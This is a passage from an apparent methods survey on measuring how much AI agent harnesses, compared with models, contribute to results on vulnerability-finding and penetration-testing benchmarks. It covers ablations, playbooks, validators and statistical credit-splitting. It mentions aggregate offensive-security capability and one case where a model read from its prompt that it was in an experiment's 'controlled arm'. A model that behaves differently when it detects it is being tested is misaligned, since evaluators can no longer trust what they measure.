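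A better baseline is a plain general-purpose agent, such as Codex or Claude Code with its default settings, running the same model on the same budget. A security team or attacker without the specialised design would probably use one of these agents. Other researchers can easily obtain them and repeat the comparison. They are also strong baselines because, as Dhakal and colleagues point out, much web hacking is ordinary programming, in which the attacker writes a script, sends a request, reads the response and revises the script.

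Dhakal and colleagues compared plain Codex with the published results of two specialised systems. MAPTA, which divides the work between coordinating, attacking and validating roles, had solved 76.9% of the XBOW challenges with GPT-5. Plain Codex averaged 67.3% with the same model, 9.6 points lower. PentestGPT V2, which adds a planner, a memory and a tree search over possible attacks, had scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2. Plain Codex averaged 79.8%, 5.2 points lower. MAPTA was also cheaper, at $21.38 for the full set against $27.71 for Codex. But Codex solved 77.9% of the challenges at least once in two passes with GPT-5, and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly more in each case than the specialised system using the same model.

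These results suggest that specialised designs help a little on a single attempt, but the evidence is weak. MAPTA solved ten more challenges than plain Codex, but two passes of plain Codex had different outcomes on 22. If MAPTA and Codex also differed on 22, MAPTA alone would have solved 16 and Codex alone 6, giving a p-value of about 0.05. More disagreement would make the evidence weaker. PentestGPT V2's lead is about five challenges, which chance could easily produce. The researchers did not rerun either system, and about 40 of the challenges needed repairs, so the systems did not face exactly the same test.

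The effect of newer models is much clearer. The same harness, plain Codex, averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit also rose from $0.75 to $5 per challenge, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges for $0.75 or less each. PentestGPT V2's best published score, with Opus 4.5, was 91%. A new harness released with GPT-5.5 could therefore beat that score even if the harness itself contributed nothing.

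Some security-specific additions may make results worse. Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex two sets of hacking instructions in place of its default behaviour, and ran each version twice. The default solved 70 challenges both times, while the instructed versions solved between 58 and 68 per run and cost more.

### Two security harnesses with opposite effects

SecPRBench tests specialised harnesses on source code. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into one of nine large projects, including Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The other seven were failed attempts to fix one. The agent gets the change, the developer's description of it and the rest of the code, with no hint about the flaw. A report counts only if Claude Opus 5.5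 judges that it explains the root cause. In 68% of the misses by general-purpose agents, the agent had reported a different problem in a file that held the flaw, which a grader that checked only the location would have counted as a find.

The researchers compared two security harnesses with the general-purpose agents from the same companies:

| Model | Harness | Recall | Findings per change | Cost per change |
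|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | Codex | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 |

(The costs are averages for GPT-5.6 sol and medians for Opus 5.5. The Opus 5.5 rows cover the 260 changes that Defending Code finished.)

Codex Security, OpenAI's security plugin for Codex, lowered recall by 8.3 points and raised the cost about fivefold. It found 9 flaws that plain Codex missed and missed 31 that plain Codex found, reporting nothing on 21 of those 31. Every change in SecPRBench contains a flaw, so reporting nothing always counts as a mistake. In everyday work most changes are harmless, and a tool that reports less often might save reviewers time overall. SecPRBench does not measure false positives on ordinary changes, so it shows that Codex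 Security is more cautious but not whether that caution is useful on balance. The researchers also ran the plugin without letting it delegate to other agents and told it not to run long builds or tests, so it might do better in another configuration.

Defending Code, a reference harness from Anthropic, raised recall by 7.7 points on the changes it finished. If the five it didn't finish count as misses, its recall is 80.0%. It found 31 flaws that plain Claude Code missed and missed 11 that plain Claude Code found (p = 0.003). It also found all ten concurrency flaws, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, while no general-purpose agent found more than six.

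Defending Code achieved this improvement at about ten times the cost per change of plain Claude Code, and it produced more than three times as many findings to read. With either harness, the first finding in the report was the right one for at most 54.6% of changes, so a developer who reads only the first finding may be no better off with Defending Code. For the price of one Defending Code review, a team could run plain Claude Code about ten times and pool the findings. The study ran each agent only once, so it did not test whether ten plain runs would find as much. Yang and colleagues call both harness comparisons descriptive because the harnesses differed in prompts and budgets as well as design.

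The same caution applies to the study's ranking of eight models, because it mixes two harnesses. The three GPT models ran in Codex and the other five in Claude Code, with different instructions and effort settings. The top four were Grok 4.6 (78.1%), GPT-6 sol (76.2%), GLM 5.3 (74.7%) and Opus 5.5 (74.0%). The gap between first and fourth place is 4.1 points, about half the size of either harness effect. The researchers treat these four as tied, and a change of harness could plausibly reorder them.

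Comparing models within one harness is safer. In Codex, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only 4 that the older model found. Changing the model alone added 20 points, more than twice as much as Defending Code added.

### How plain is a plain agent?

One objection to this baseline is that Codex and Claude Code are themselves elaborate harnesses. Companies put a great deal of engineering into them and may train their models to work well inside them. If so, a small gap between a specialised harness and Codex could mean that the two are about equally good, rather than that harnesses contribute little.

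The evidence on engineering mostly goes against this objection, at least for strong models on general software tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the two products with the general-purpose harnesses METR uses for its own tests. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple loop (act, look at the result, repeat) in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, no better than chance. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in only 14.5%. Liu and Han found much the same with the newer Opus 5.5, which solved 36 or 37 of their 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

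Weaker models seem to need more support from the harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with its successor. Galea Curmi's *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) similarly found that, in vulnerability discovery, a richer prompt and a map of the program's function calls helped smaller models far more than the strongest one.

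The point about training is harder to dismiss. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that some of what a model learns carries over. A model trained in one harness improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses it had never used. But a model trained in all three improved by 9.5 and 20.3 points in those two, so much of the benefit depended on practice in the particular harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found that performance still differed substantially between harnesses even after training in several.

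A harness can also be fitted to a particular model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds a harness for a given model, and tests it on defensive security tasks. A harness built for one model lowered another model's success rate by 12.2 points, and each model improved most with its own harness. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that Codex may have had a similar advantage in their harness swap, since OpenAI designed it around GPT models. Their study used only OpenAI's models, so it cannot separate the quality of Codex's design from its fit with those models.

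OpenHands may suit some models better than others. It did badly with Sonnet 4.5 in *CyberGym-E2E*, but *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash located 7 of 31 difficult vulnerabilities when run in OpenHands and only 3 in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 located 2 in OpenHands and 4 in Claude Code. These numbers are too small to be statistically significant, and the agents had a description of each flaw, but the reversal is a reason not to generalise from a harness swap tested with a single model.

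The plain agent is still a reasonable baseline despite this objection, but the objection changes what the comparison means. The gap between a specialised design and Codex measures what specialisation adds to a good general-purpose product, not how much harnesses contribute in total. If the model has trained in the vendor's agent, that agent is harder to beat, and a specialised design may lose only because the model wasn't trained in it.

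Two baselines would help tell these cases apart: the vendor's own agent and a minimal one such as mini-SWE-agent, each run more than once with the same model and budget. If they score about the same, the vendor's engineering and training probably don't make its agent a much stronger baseline. If the specialised design beats the minimal agent but only matches the vendor's, it helps the model, but a team that already has the vendor's agent gains little by switching.

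## Removing or adding one component of the harness

To find out which part of a harness makes the difference, a tester can remove or replace one component, rerun the same tasks with the same model, and compare the results. This is a *component ablation*, and it measures

E(full harness & W) − E(harness without the component & W)

where W includes the model, the budget and every other part of the harness. A tester can also work in the opposite direction, starting from a plain agent and adding one component.

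The measured effect of a component depends on what the agent does without it. For instance, an agent without a file-selection step might choose files itself or work through all of them.

The apparent effect of removing a component also depends on the measure used. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a detector that judged 202 samples of Python code, about half of them vulnerable and the rest fixed. The detector normally looked up similar examples before deciding. Removing the examples raised the share of vulnerable samples it flagged (its recall) from 82.7% to 92.0%, but also raised the share of fixed samples it flagged from 85.0% to 94.1%. Recall alone would suggest that the examples were harmful, when removing them only made the detector flag more code of both kinds. With or without the examples, it flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code.

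Some of the best evidence on single components comes from VulnBench 2.0, a benchmark that the security company Snyk published in October 2026. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes blind tests of nine tools on 20 open-source web applications containing 108 known vulnerabilities. To count as correct, a tool's finding has to give the right type of flaw and the right location. For most of the flaws, the location means both the point where an attacker's input enters the program and the dangerous operation it reaches, each to within two lines.

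All five authors work for Snyk, and one of the nine tools is Snyk Code, a conventional code scanner. It came first with 89 matches, ahead of Claude Code running Opus 5 with 85, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The comparisons below are between AI tools, so this conflict of interest affects them less. But a finding that AI tools overlook whole classes of flaw would still benefit Snyk, because it sells an alternative.

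### Choosing what the model reads

DeepSec, one of the harnesses in VulnBench, scans the code without a model to decide which files the model will examine. This scan kept at least one relevant file for only 56 of the 108 vulnerabilities, so even a perfect model could have found at most 56. With Opus 5, DeepSec matched 37 under a more lenient rule about location. File selection accounts for 52 of the 71 it missed.

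The ceiling varied by programming language. The scan kept a relevant file for all 12 Java vulnerabilities and 23 of the 30 in JavaScript and TypeScript, but for only 11 of the 32 in Go and 10 of the 34 in Python. In one Python application, it selected only a Dockerfile, which holds instructions for packaging the program.

A ceiling like this also makes model swaps less informative. Two models might differ greatly in how well they read Go code, but in DeepSec neither would find flaws in the Go files it never received.

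Developers often don't know the largest share of real flaws that their harness could find. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, describe a harness that keeps only the functions that outside input can reach. Across eight projects, this cut 64,132 functions to 2,281 before any model ran. The whole search cost $1,461, and they estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the filter. They do not measure how many real flaws were in the 61,851 discarded functions. Checking how many flaws the filter loses would cost little, because a tester can run it alone on code with known flaws and count how many remain.

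Good selection can also raise recall. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) looked for broken access control, which lets a user see or change something that belongs to someone else. A plain agent found 3 of the 30 published examples they collected from 25 web applications. They then added a component that lists each application's routes, the addresses at which it accepts requests, and gives each route to its own agent. With the same model, this version found 18.

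Much of the gain probably comes from searching more. The plain agent was allowed 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the task complete. The applications have a median of 220 routes, so the new component added much more work as well as a way to organise it. The average number of reports per application rose from 6 to 119. Running the plain agent repeatedly until it had cost as much as the agent with the new component would help separate the effect of more work from the effect of organising it, but Duarte and colleagues did not do this.

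Their route list also limits detection, because it left out the vulnerable route in 3 of the 30 cases. When Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model, built the list, it left out the same three routes. It was slightly better at recognising flaws in the listed routes, reporting 22 of 27 compared with the original model's 19.

### Changing the review instructions

The instructions for Claude Code's built-in security review command restrict what the model reports. The model must leave out flaws that let an attacker tie up a program with text that is very slow to match against a pattern. It should report open redirects and prototype pollution only when it has extremely high confidence. An open redirect sends a visitor to an address the attacker chooses, and prototype pollution lets an attacker alter properties that many objects in a JavaScript program share.

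Twenty of the VulnBench vulnerabilities belong to these three classes, and Opus 5 matched 9 of them when it used the built-in command. Tal and colleagues then replaced the command with a general audit prompt and kept the model and its reasoning effort the same:

| Class of vulnerability | Built-in command | General audit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open redirect (11) | 5 | 9 |
| Prototype pollution (6) | 4 | 5 |
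| Slow pattern matching (3) | 0 | 2 |
| All three restricted classes (20) | 9 | 16 |
| Most other vulnerabilities (78) | 69 | 71 |

The general prompt matched every flaw in the restricted classes that the built-in command matched, plus seven that the command missed (p = 0.016). With the same model, Opus 5, the share of flaws matched in these classes rose from fewer than half to most.

Before they analysed the results by class, Tal and colleagues wrote down three criteria that would count as support for their explanation. The new prompt had to add at least 5 matches among the 20 restricted flaws. Disagreements between the two versions on those flaws had to favour the new prompt by at least 3 to 1. Recall on the other 78 flaws could not change by more than 5 percentage points. The results met all three criteria, with a gain of 7 matches, a 7-to-0 split in disagreements and a 2.6-point change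 in recall.

VulnBench has 14 classes of flaw, so without thresholds fixed in advance, a researcher can nearly always find a few classes in which one version did better and then think of a reason. The limit on the other 78 flaws checks whether the prompt was simply better all round, since such a prompt should have improved those results too.

The safeguard was incomplete, however, because Tal and colleagues had already seen the new prompt average 89% recall on the first nine applications, while the built-in command had averaged 79% on all 20. They had reason to expect a gain, although they did not yet know where it would appear. The command had also left less room for improvement outside the restricted classes. The new prompt recovered 7 of the 11 flaws that the command had missed inside those classes and a net 2 of the 9 outside them, which still suggests that the restrictions mattered,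 but less strongly than the raw totals do.

The experiment also replaced the entire command, so the restrictions were not the only difference. Deleting only the restrictions would be a cleaner test. The two versions ran once each, about a month apart. The comparison covers 19 applications because the runs on the last one failed.

Across the 19 applications, dropping the command raised matches from 83 to 93 out of 105 and barely lowered the share of reports that matched a known flaw, from 74.8% to 73.2%. The new prompt put Opus 5 ahead of Snyk Code, which matched 87, so this result does not favor the authors' employer. Like SecPRBench, however, VulnBench does not show whether reporting less would save reviewers time on ordinary code.

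### Growing a playbook from nothing

Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of written guidance more thoroughly. Their system, EvoHunt, keeps the model and harness fixed and changes only a playbook, which starts out empty.

One agent audits a project that has a known vulnerability. An evaluator compares its report with the published advisory and examines the evidence. A third agent edits the playbook to address the failures. In the next round, the edited version and the previous best version both run on the same batch of cases, and the next edit starts from whichever does better. Wang and colleagues trained the playbooks on 813 advisories from 2023 to 2025 and tested them without further edits on 371 advisories from the first four months of 2026. After 38 accepted revisions, GPT-5.4's playbook was 1,616 lines long and GLM-5.1's was 2,177.

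They scored the results in two ways. A *target match* means that the agent reported the vulnerability in the advisory, with the right component and root cause. A *working exploit* also requires a run that demonstrates the full harm, such as reading a file that should be off limits. Wang and colleagues then passed each finished playbook to two smaller Qwen models, with a short supplement adapted to the new model:

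| Model | Playbook | Target matches (of 371) | Working exploits (of 371) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 6 (1.6%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 (6.2%) | 23 (6.2%) |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 36 (9.7%) | 18 (4.9%) |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 (11.3%) | 31 (8.4%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 (2.4%) | 8 (2.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GPT-5.4 | 19 (5.1%) | 17 (4.6%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GLM-5.1 | 24 (6.5%) | 15 (4.0%) |
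| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 (1.1%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GPT-5.4 | 7 (1.9%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GLM-5.1 | 17 (4.6%) | 7 (1.9%) |

(GPT-5.4 ran in Codex and the other models in OpenCode.)

GPT-5.4's exploit rate rose nearly sixfold and its target-match rate rose less than fourfold, both to 6.2%. Even GLM-5.1 with its playbook missed almost nine out of ten targets. These rates understate how many flaws the agents found, because finding a different real vulnerability in the same project counts as a miss. Still, an agent can make a large relative gain and have a poor chance of finding any particular flaw.

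The two measures can also rank systems differently. OpenAI's Codex Security, which Wang and colleagues included for reference, matched 34 targets but exploited only 13 of them. GPT-5.4 with its playbook matched fewer targets but exploited more.

GPT-5.4's gain in matches is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test gives a p-value of at most about 0.002, however the two sets of finds overlap). GLM-5.1's rise from 36 to 42 is much weaker evidence. It is not statistically significant if the playbook made the model miss even one target it had found without it, and Wang and colleagues report that such losses occurred in their experiments.

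Passing on a playbook clearly helped in some cases. GLM-5.1's playbook raised the smallest model's matches from 4 to 17. GPT-5.4's playbook raised them only to 7, which could be chance, and exploits fell from 4 to 3. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the playbooks' style. GLM-5.1's playbook spells out each step and contains more than thirty instructions to list everything or keep auditing, while GPT-5.4's leaves more to the agent's judgement. These results also include the effect of the supplement, so they measure the playbook and its adaptation together.

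Better standards of evidence seem to explain much of GPT-5.4's improvement. The share of its reports that qualified as serious vulnerabilities rose from 10.7% to 27.1%. When people checked a sample of qualifying reports that did not match the target, 5 of 17 were false without the playbook and none of 25 with it. GPT-5.4 also judged the whole experiment, which might have favoured reports written in a style it scores highly, but the human check suggests that the reports became more reliable. Each playbook came from a single training run, and another run might produce a better or worse one.

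*ChainAgent* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, in which researchers removed written guidance from a finished system for auditing web applications. Without its guidance on how to search, the system found 109 true vulnerabilities instead of 136, and its false positives rose from 9 to 20. The guidance again improved both measures, but the system still found 80% as many vulnerabilities without it.

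### Checking findings before reporting them

A validation step examines each proposed finding and discards those that lack support. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested such a step by running an agent 20 times against a deliberately vulnerable online shop, ten times with validation and ten times without, in random order. He fixed the design and statistical tests beforehand. Removing validation lowered the share of reported findings that were true from a median of 47% to 35% (p = 0.009). The agent found 25% of the known flaws with validation and 20% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

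This validation step combined a second model that assessed each finding with fixed rules for accepting or rejecting it. In a follow-up of 40 runs, Moutesidis switched the two parts on and off separately. The second model's verdicts removed 29 findings, while the rules removed none on their own, so the filtering came from the second model. With both parts on, the system wrongly rejected five of 81 true findings. A model from the same family as the agent labelled which findings were true, and a planned human check had not yet taken place.

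Duarte and colleagues added a step that makes the agent state which rule a route should enforce and describe a request that would break it. This cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77, while the number of known flaws found went from 18 to 19. A model acting as judge confirmed 50.8% of reports with the step and 40.5% without it, but a security reviewer who checked a sample blind confirmed 42% with it and 43% without. The step saves reading time without reducing the number of known flaws found, but it may not make the remaining reports more accurate.

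Validation can lower or raise recall, depending on where it comes in the process. A validator at the end can only discard findings, some of which may be real. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that removing such a validator from a system for auditing programs on the Ethereum blockchain raised the false-positive rate from 49% to 86% but also recovered some real flaws, mostly of medium or low severity. A validator in the middle can raise recall by freeing time for better findings. When the validator was removed from the system in *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), the number of flaws found fell from 36 to 30 out of 40, because the system spent time trying to trigger suspected flaws that the validator would have rejected.

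Even in FuzzingBrain V2, one flaw turned up only when the validator was off, a loss that the better total hides.

### Reporting the right line

An agent can find a flaw and still lose credit because of how it reports the location. Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol reported the right type of flaw in the right file for 80 of the 108 VulnBench vulnerabilities, but it got credit for only 34 under the two-line rule.

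The reported line was usually slightly above the vulnerable one. In one application, an attacker could inject commands into a function that creates PDF files. Codex Security reported the first line of the function, six lines above the dangerous call. A developer who opened the file would probably see the problem at once, but the benchmark counted the report as a miss.

Tal and colleagues measured this effect by rescoring the saved reports. Widening the tolerance from two lines to ten raised Codex Security's total with GPT-5.6 Sol from 34 matches to 71, while no Claude Code configuration gained more than 3. Codex Security's deficit against Opus 5 in Claude Code therefore shrank from 51 matches to at most 17, so most of the apparent difference in detection was a difference in reporting.

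The same pattern appeared with all three models that ran in Codex Security, which suggests that the harness is responsible. But all three belong to the GPT-5.6 family, so the pattern could also come from the models. Changing only the instruction about which line to report would show which one is responsible.

### When removing one part misleads

Removing components one at a time can give wrong answers when their effects overlap. Suppose a harness produces 20 false reports and has two checks to catch them. One check reruns the attack, and the other asks a second model for its opinion. With invented numbers, suppose that either check would catch the same 16 false reports:

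| Checks in use | False reports that remain |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Rerun only | 4 |
| Second model only | 4 |
| Neither | 20 |

Removing either the rerun or the second model leaves the number of false reports at 4, but removing both would raise it to 20. A tester who removes only one at a time would conclude that both checks are useless, so the tester has to remove them together to see their effect. Adding them one at a time is also misleading, because whichever check is added first appears to account for the entire reduction of 16.

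*NetAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, reports that removing the system's store of knowledge about attacks lowered its score by 5 points out of 100 when it also had trained classifiers, and by 69 points when it did not.

A model can sometimes make up for a missing component. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that writes the small programs connecting a fuzzer to the code under test (also called harnesses, in a different sense of the word). When the agent did not have the tools that map which functions call which, its programs still covered 17.5% of lines, compared with 17.7% with the tools, because it worked out most of the structure by reading the code. However, the number of working programs fell from 96 to 88 out of 100. Removing the tools might have affected a weaker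 model much more.

Components that depend on each other create the opposite problem. FuzzingBrain V2 found 9 of the 12 hardest flaws in its test. It found only 1 without the tools that let it run the program and observe the result, and none without the fuzzer that it aims at suspicious code. If each loss were credited to the missing component, the tools would account for 8 of the 9 flaws and the fuzzer for all 9. Across the full set of 40 flaws, removing each of five components in turn reduced the number found by 8, 6, 7, 1 and 17. These losses add up to 39, more than the 36 flaws that the complete system found, so they cannot be shares of the total.

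Removing both components together shows which situation applies. They can partly replace each other if the joint loss is larger than the sum of their separate losses, and they depend on each other if it is smaller. *APT-Agent* (2026), on automated penetration testing, reports that its full system succeeded in 59 of 70 attempts. Removing one module reduced the number of successes by 9, removing another reduced it by 13, and removing both reduced it by 21. This is close to the 22 expected from adding the separate losses, so single removals are a fair guide for those two modules.

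Testing every combination takes many runs, because each extra component doubles the number of versions. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components on question-answering and mathematics tasks. With one small model and an agent that had only tools, adding a step where the agent reviewed its own work lowered its average score from 0.233 to 0.193. When the agent also had instructions for structured reasoning, the review step made almost no difference (0.215 and 0.220). These interactions nearly vanished with the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, so they may matter less for the models that now find vulnerabilities. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests only 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen so that interactions between pairs do not distort the estimate for any single component.

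Prompts and playbooks are also hard to test by removal, because an agent always needs some instructions. If the tester replaces a careful prompt with one vague sentence, the experiment compares good instructions with bad ones and exaggerates what the careful prompt adds. This may partly explain both large gains described above. The plain agent of Duarte and colleagues usually stopped long before its limit, and much of GLM-5.1's playbook consists of reminders to keep going. One sentence telling the plain agent not to stop early might have closed part of the gap.

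A fairer control is the prompt that a competent user would write in an hour, run with the same budget and stopping rule. Sheng and colleagues came close to this by removing everything from their system except the written checklist and the loop for fixing programs that failed to build. With the same model, the reduced version produced 79 working programs out of 100 and the full system produced 96. Because the control kept the checklist, the difference of 17 is a more believable estimate of what the removed components add.

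The tester must also make sure that the prompt does not reveal the experiment to the model and that the component is really gone. Moutesidis had to discard one result from an early trial because the model could read in the prompt that it was reproducing "a controlled arm" of an experiment. In another version, he had switched off the agent's memory, but the switch only stopped new entries, and the agent could still read the records of every previous run. If that version had performed as well as the full system, a tester could easily have concluded that memory was useless.

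## Crossing models with harnesses to estimate shares

Whole models and whole harnesses can overlap or depend on each other in the same way as single components. Suppose a weak and a strong model each search the same code in a plain harness and in a rich one, and find these shares of the known flaws (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% |
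| Strong model | 40% | 50% |

One tester replaces the weak model with the strong one in the plain harness and measures a gain of 30 percentage points. Another keeps the weak model, replaces the plain harness with the rich one, and measures a gain of 20 points. Both measurements are correct, but adding them to the 10% of flaws that the weak model finds in the plain harness gives 60%. The strong model in the rich harness actually finds 50%, because it gains only 10 points from the rich harness, which neither tester measured.

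The 10 missing points are the interaction, which is negative because the rich harness adds 20 points for the weak model and only 10 for the strong one. To estimate the interaction, a tester needs a full grid, in which every model runs in every harness.

### Splitting the credit

Upgrading both the model and the harness adds 40 points, and the split again depends on the order. The model accounts for 30 of those points if upgraded first and 20 if upgraded second, and the harness accounts for the rest.

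Averaging over both orders gives a single answer:

Model: (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points

Harness: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a coalition's gains among its members. The credits always add up to the full gain, and they don't depend on which upgrade is counted first. In the earlier invented example, where two upgrades raised the count from 2 flaws to 10, the Shapley value credits the model with 2.5 of the 8 additional flaws and the harness with 5.5.

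The method splits the interaction equally between the two upgrades, a convention that no experiment could show to be correct. Few teams need the resulting 25-point average for the strong model, because they would gain 30 points from it with the plain harness or 20 with the rich one. The number of runs also grows quickly as more factors are included. Dividing credit among the model, the harness, the budget and human help means averaging over 24 orders, which requires results for all 16 combinations of old and new.

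### Percentage points or odds

Whether there is an interaction at all can depend on the scale. Here is a second invented table:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 15% | 10 | 1.21 |
| Strong model | 50% | 65% | 15 | 0.62 |

The strong model gained more percentage points from the rich harness, but the weak model gained about twice as much in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They more than tripled for the weak model and nearly doubled for the strong one.

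Percentage points are better for estimating how many more flaws a harness will find, but log-odds are better for comparing models at very different levels, because a model that already succeeds 96% of the time cannot gain 10 points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming benchmark, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across three harnesses, and the score of Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5. Inkling looks about eight times as sensitive to the harness in points but less than three times as sensitive in log-odds, because GLM-5.3 scored around 96% with all three.

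No change of scale can remove a reversal, in which one harness does better than another with one model and worse with a different model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals in the public results of SWE-bench Verified. An agent from the software company EPAM did better than Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse with GPT-4o. The evidence for this reversal may be weaker than p < 0.001 suggests, because the test did not allow for how much a harness can change between versions with the same name. EPAM's result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an average of three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

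### From a grid to shares

With more than two models or harnesses, researchers usually divide up the variation in the scores. They compare each model's average with the overall average, and do the same for each harness. The interaction is what remains. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, calculate it for each pairing as

interaction = pair's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

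A positive value means the pair does better than expected from its model and harness alone. Squaring and summing these differences gives the shares of the variation due to models, harnesses and pairings.

In the first invented table, the models average 20% and 45%, and the harnesses average 25% and 40%. The differences, 25 and 15 points, equal the Shapley values. The shares of variation are 71% for the model, 26% for the harness and 3% for the interaction. These shares are based on squared differences, which turn a ratio of 25 to 15 into one of 625 to 225. A 26% share makes the harness effect seem minor, although it is 60% as large as the model effect.

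Definitions also differ on which share includes the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies this method to medical tasks, counts it in the "harness share", but another researcher could just as reasonably count it in the model's share.

### Estimates from public leaderboards

Full grids are expensive, so some researchers estimate the shares from leaderboards, where many teams have already submitted results. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adapts a method from educational testing, which separates the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. The equation, in simplified notation, is

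ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + μ + γ + δ − xβ − ε

P is the chance that an agent solves a particular task, so the left side is the log-odds of success. β₀ sets the overall level. μ is the model's contribution in any harness, γ is the harness's contribution with any model, and δ is the remaining effect of this particular pair. Together, μ, γ and δ make up the agent's ability. The last two terms are the task's difficulty, where xβ is the part that known features, such as the task's software project, can predict, and ε is the rest.

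Bulut estimates how widely μ, γ and δ vary. Each one's share is its variance divided by the sum of all three:

| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

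(Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, such as compiling software.)

The first row is unreliable because the data are sparse. Of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. If a company runs its own model in its own harness and nobody else uses either, the data cannot show whether a high score is due to the model or the harness. The estimated split then depends mostly on the statistical assumptions.

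To get around this, Bulut repeatedly removed every run whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness appeared with only one model. The remaining connected core has 10 models and 10 harnesses. With so few, the 95% intervals are very wide, from 54% to 93% for the model's share and from 2% to 39% for the harness's. The harness term is not statistically significant in the core (p = 0.11), although that test is conservative.

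The drop in the harness's share from 38% to 14% also partly reflects a change of sample. The share fell mainly because the models in the core differ more from one another. The estimated variance of the models rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while that of the harnesses fell only from 1.19 to 0.85.

Terminal-Bench is better evidence, since 29 of its 55 models ran in more than one harness and most runs attempted each task five times. The interval for the harness's share is 4% to 14%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also suggests that models matter more than harnesses. Across a range of benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four harnesses. But this comparison favours the models, because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider in a larger group.

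The pair term is small but matters. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) had used a similar equation without it, and so assumed that a good harness helps every model equally. Bulut tested that assumption and rejected it on both leaderboards. However, the pair term also absorbs random variation between runs and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the harness or a larger number of attempts. Bad data can also inflate it. Bulut dropped two SWE-bench runs with broken files, one of which marked every task as failed although the team had reported a score of 69.6%. Keeping them would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

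Bulut also tested how well the equation predicts the score of a model and a harness that had each appeared on a benchmark but never together. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Using the average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the harness did not help. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the harness reduced the error slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

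### A large swing and a small share

These estimates seem to conflict with experiments in which the harness changed a model's score enormously. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a full grid of five models and three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness was a simple loop. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks the answer. The third wrote a plan and then carried it out. On the harder questions, the models scored:

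| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
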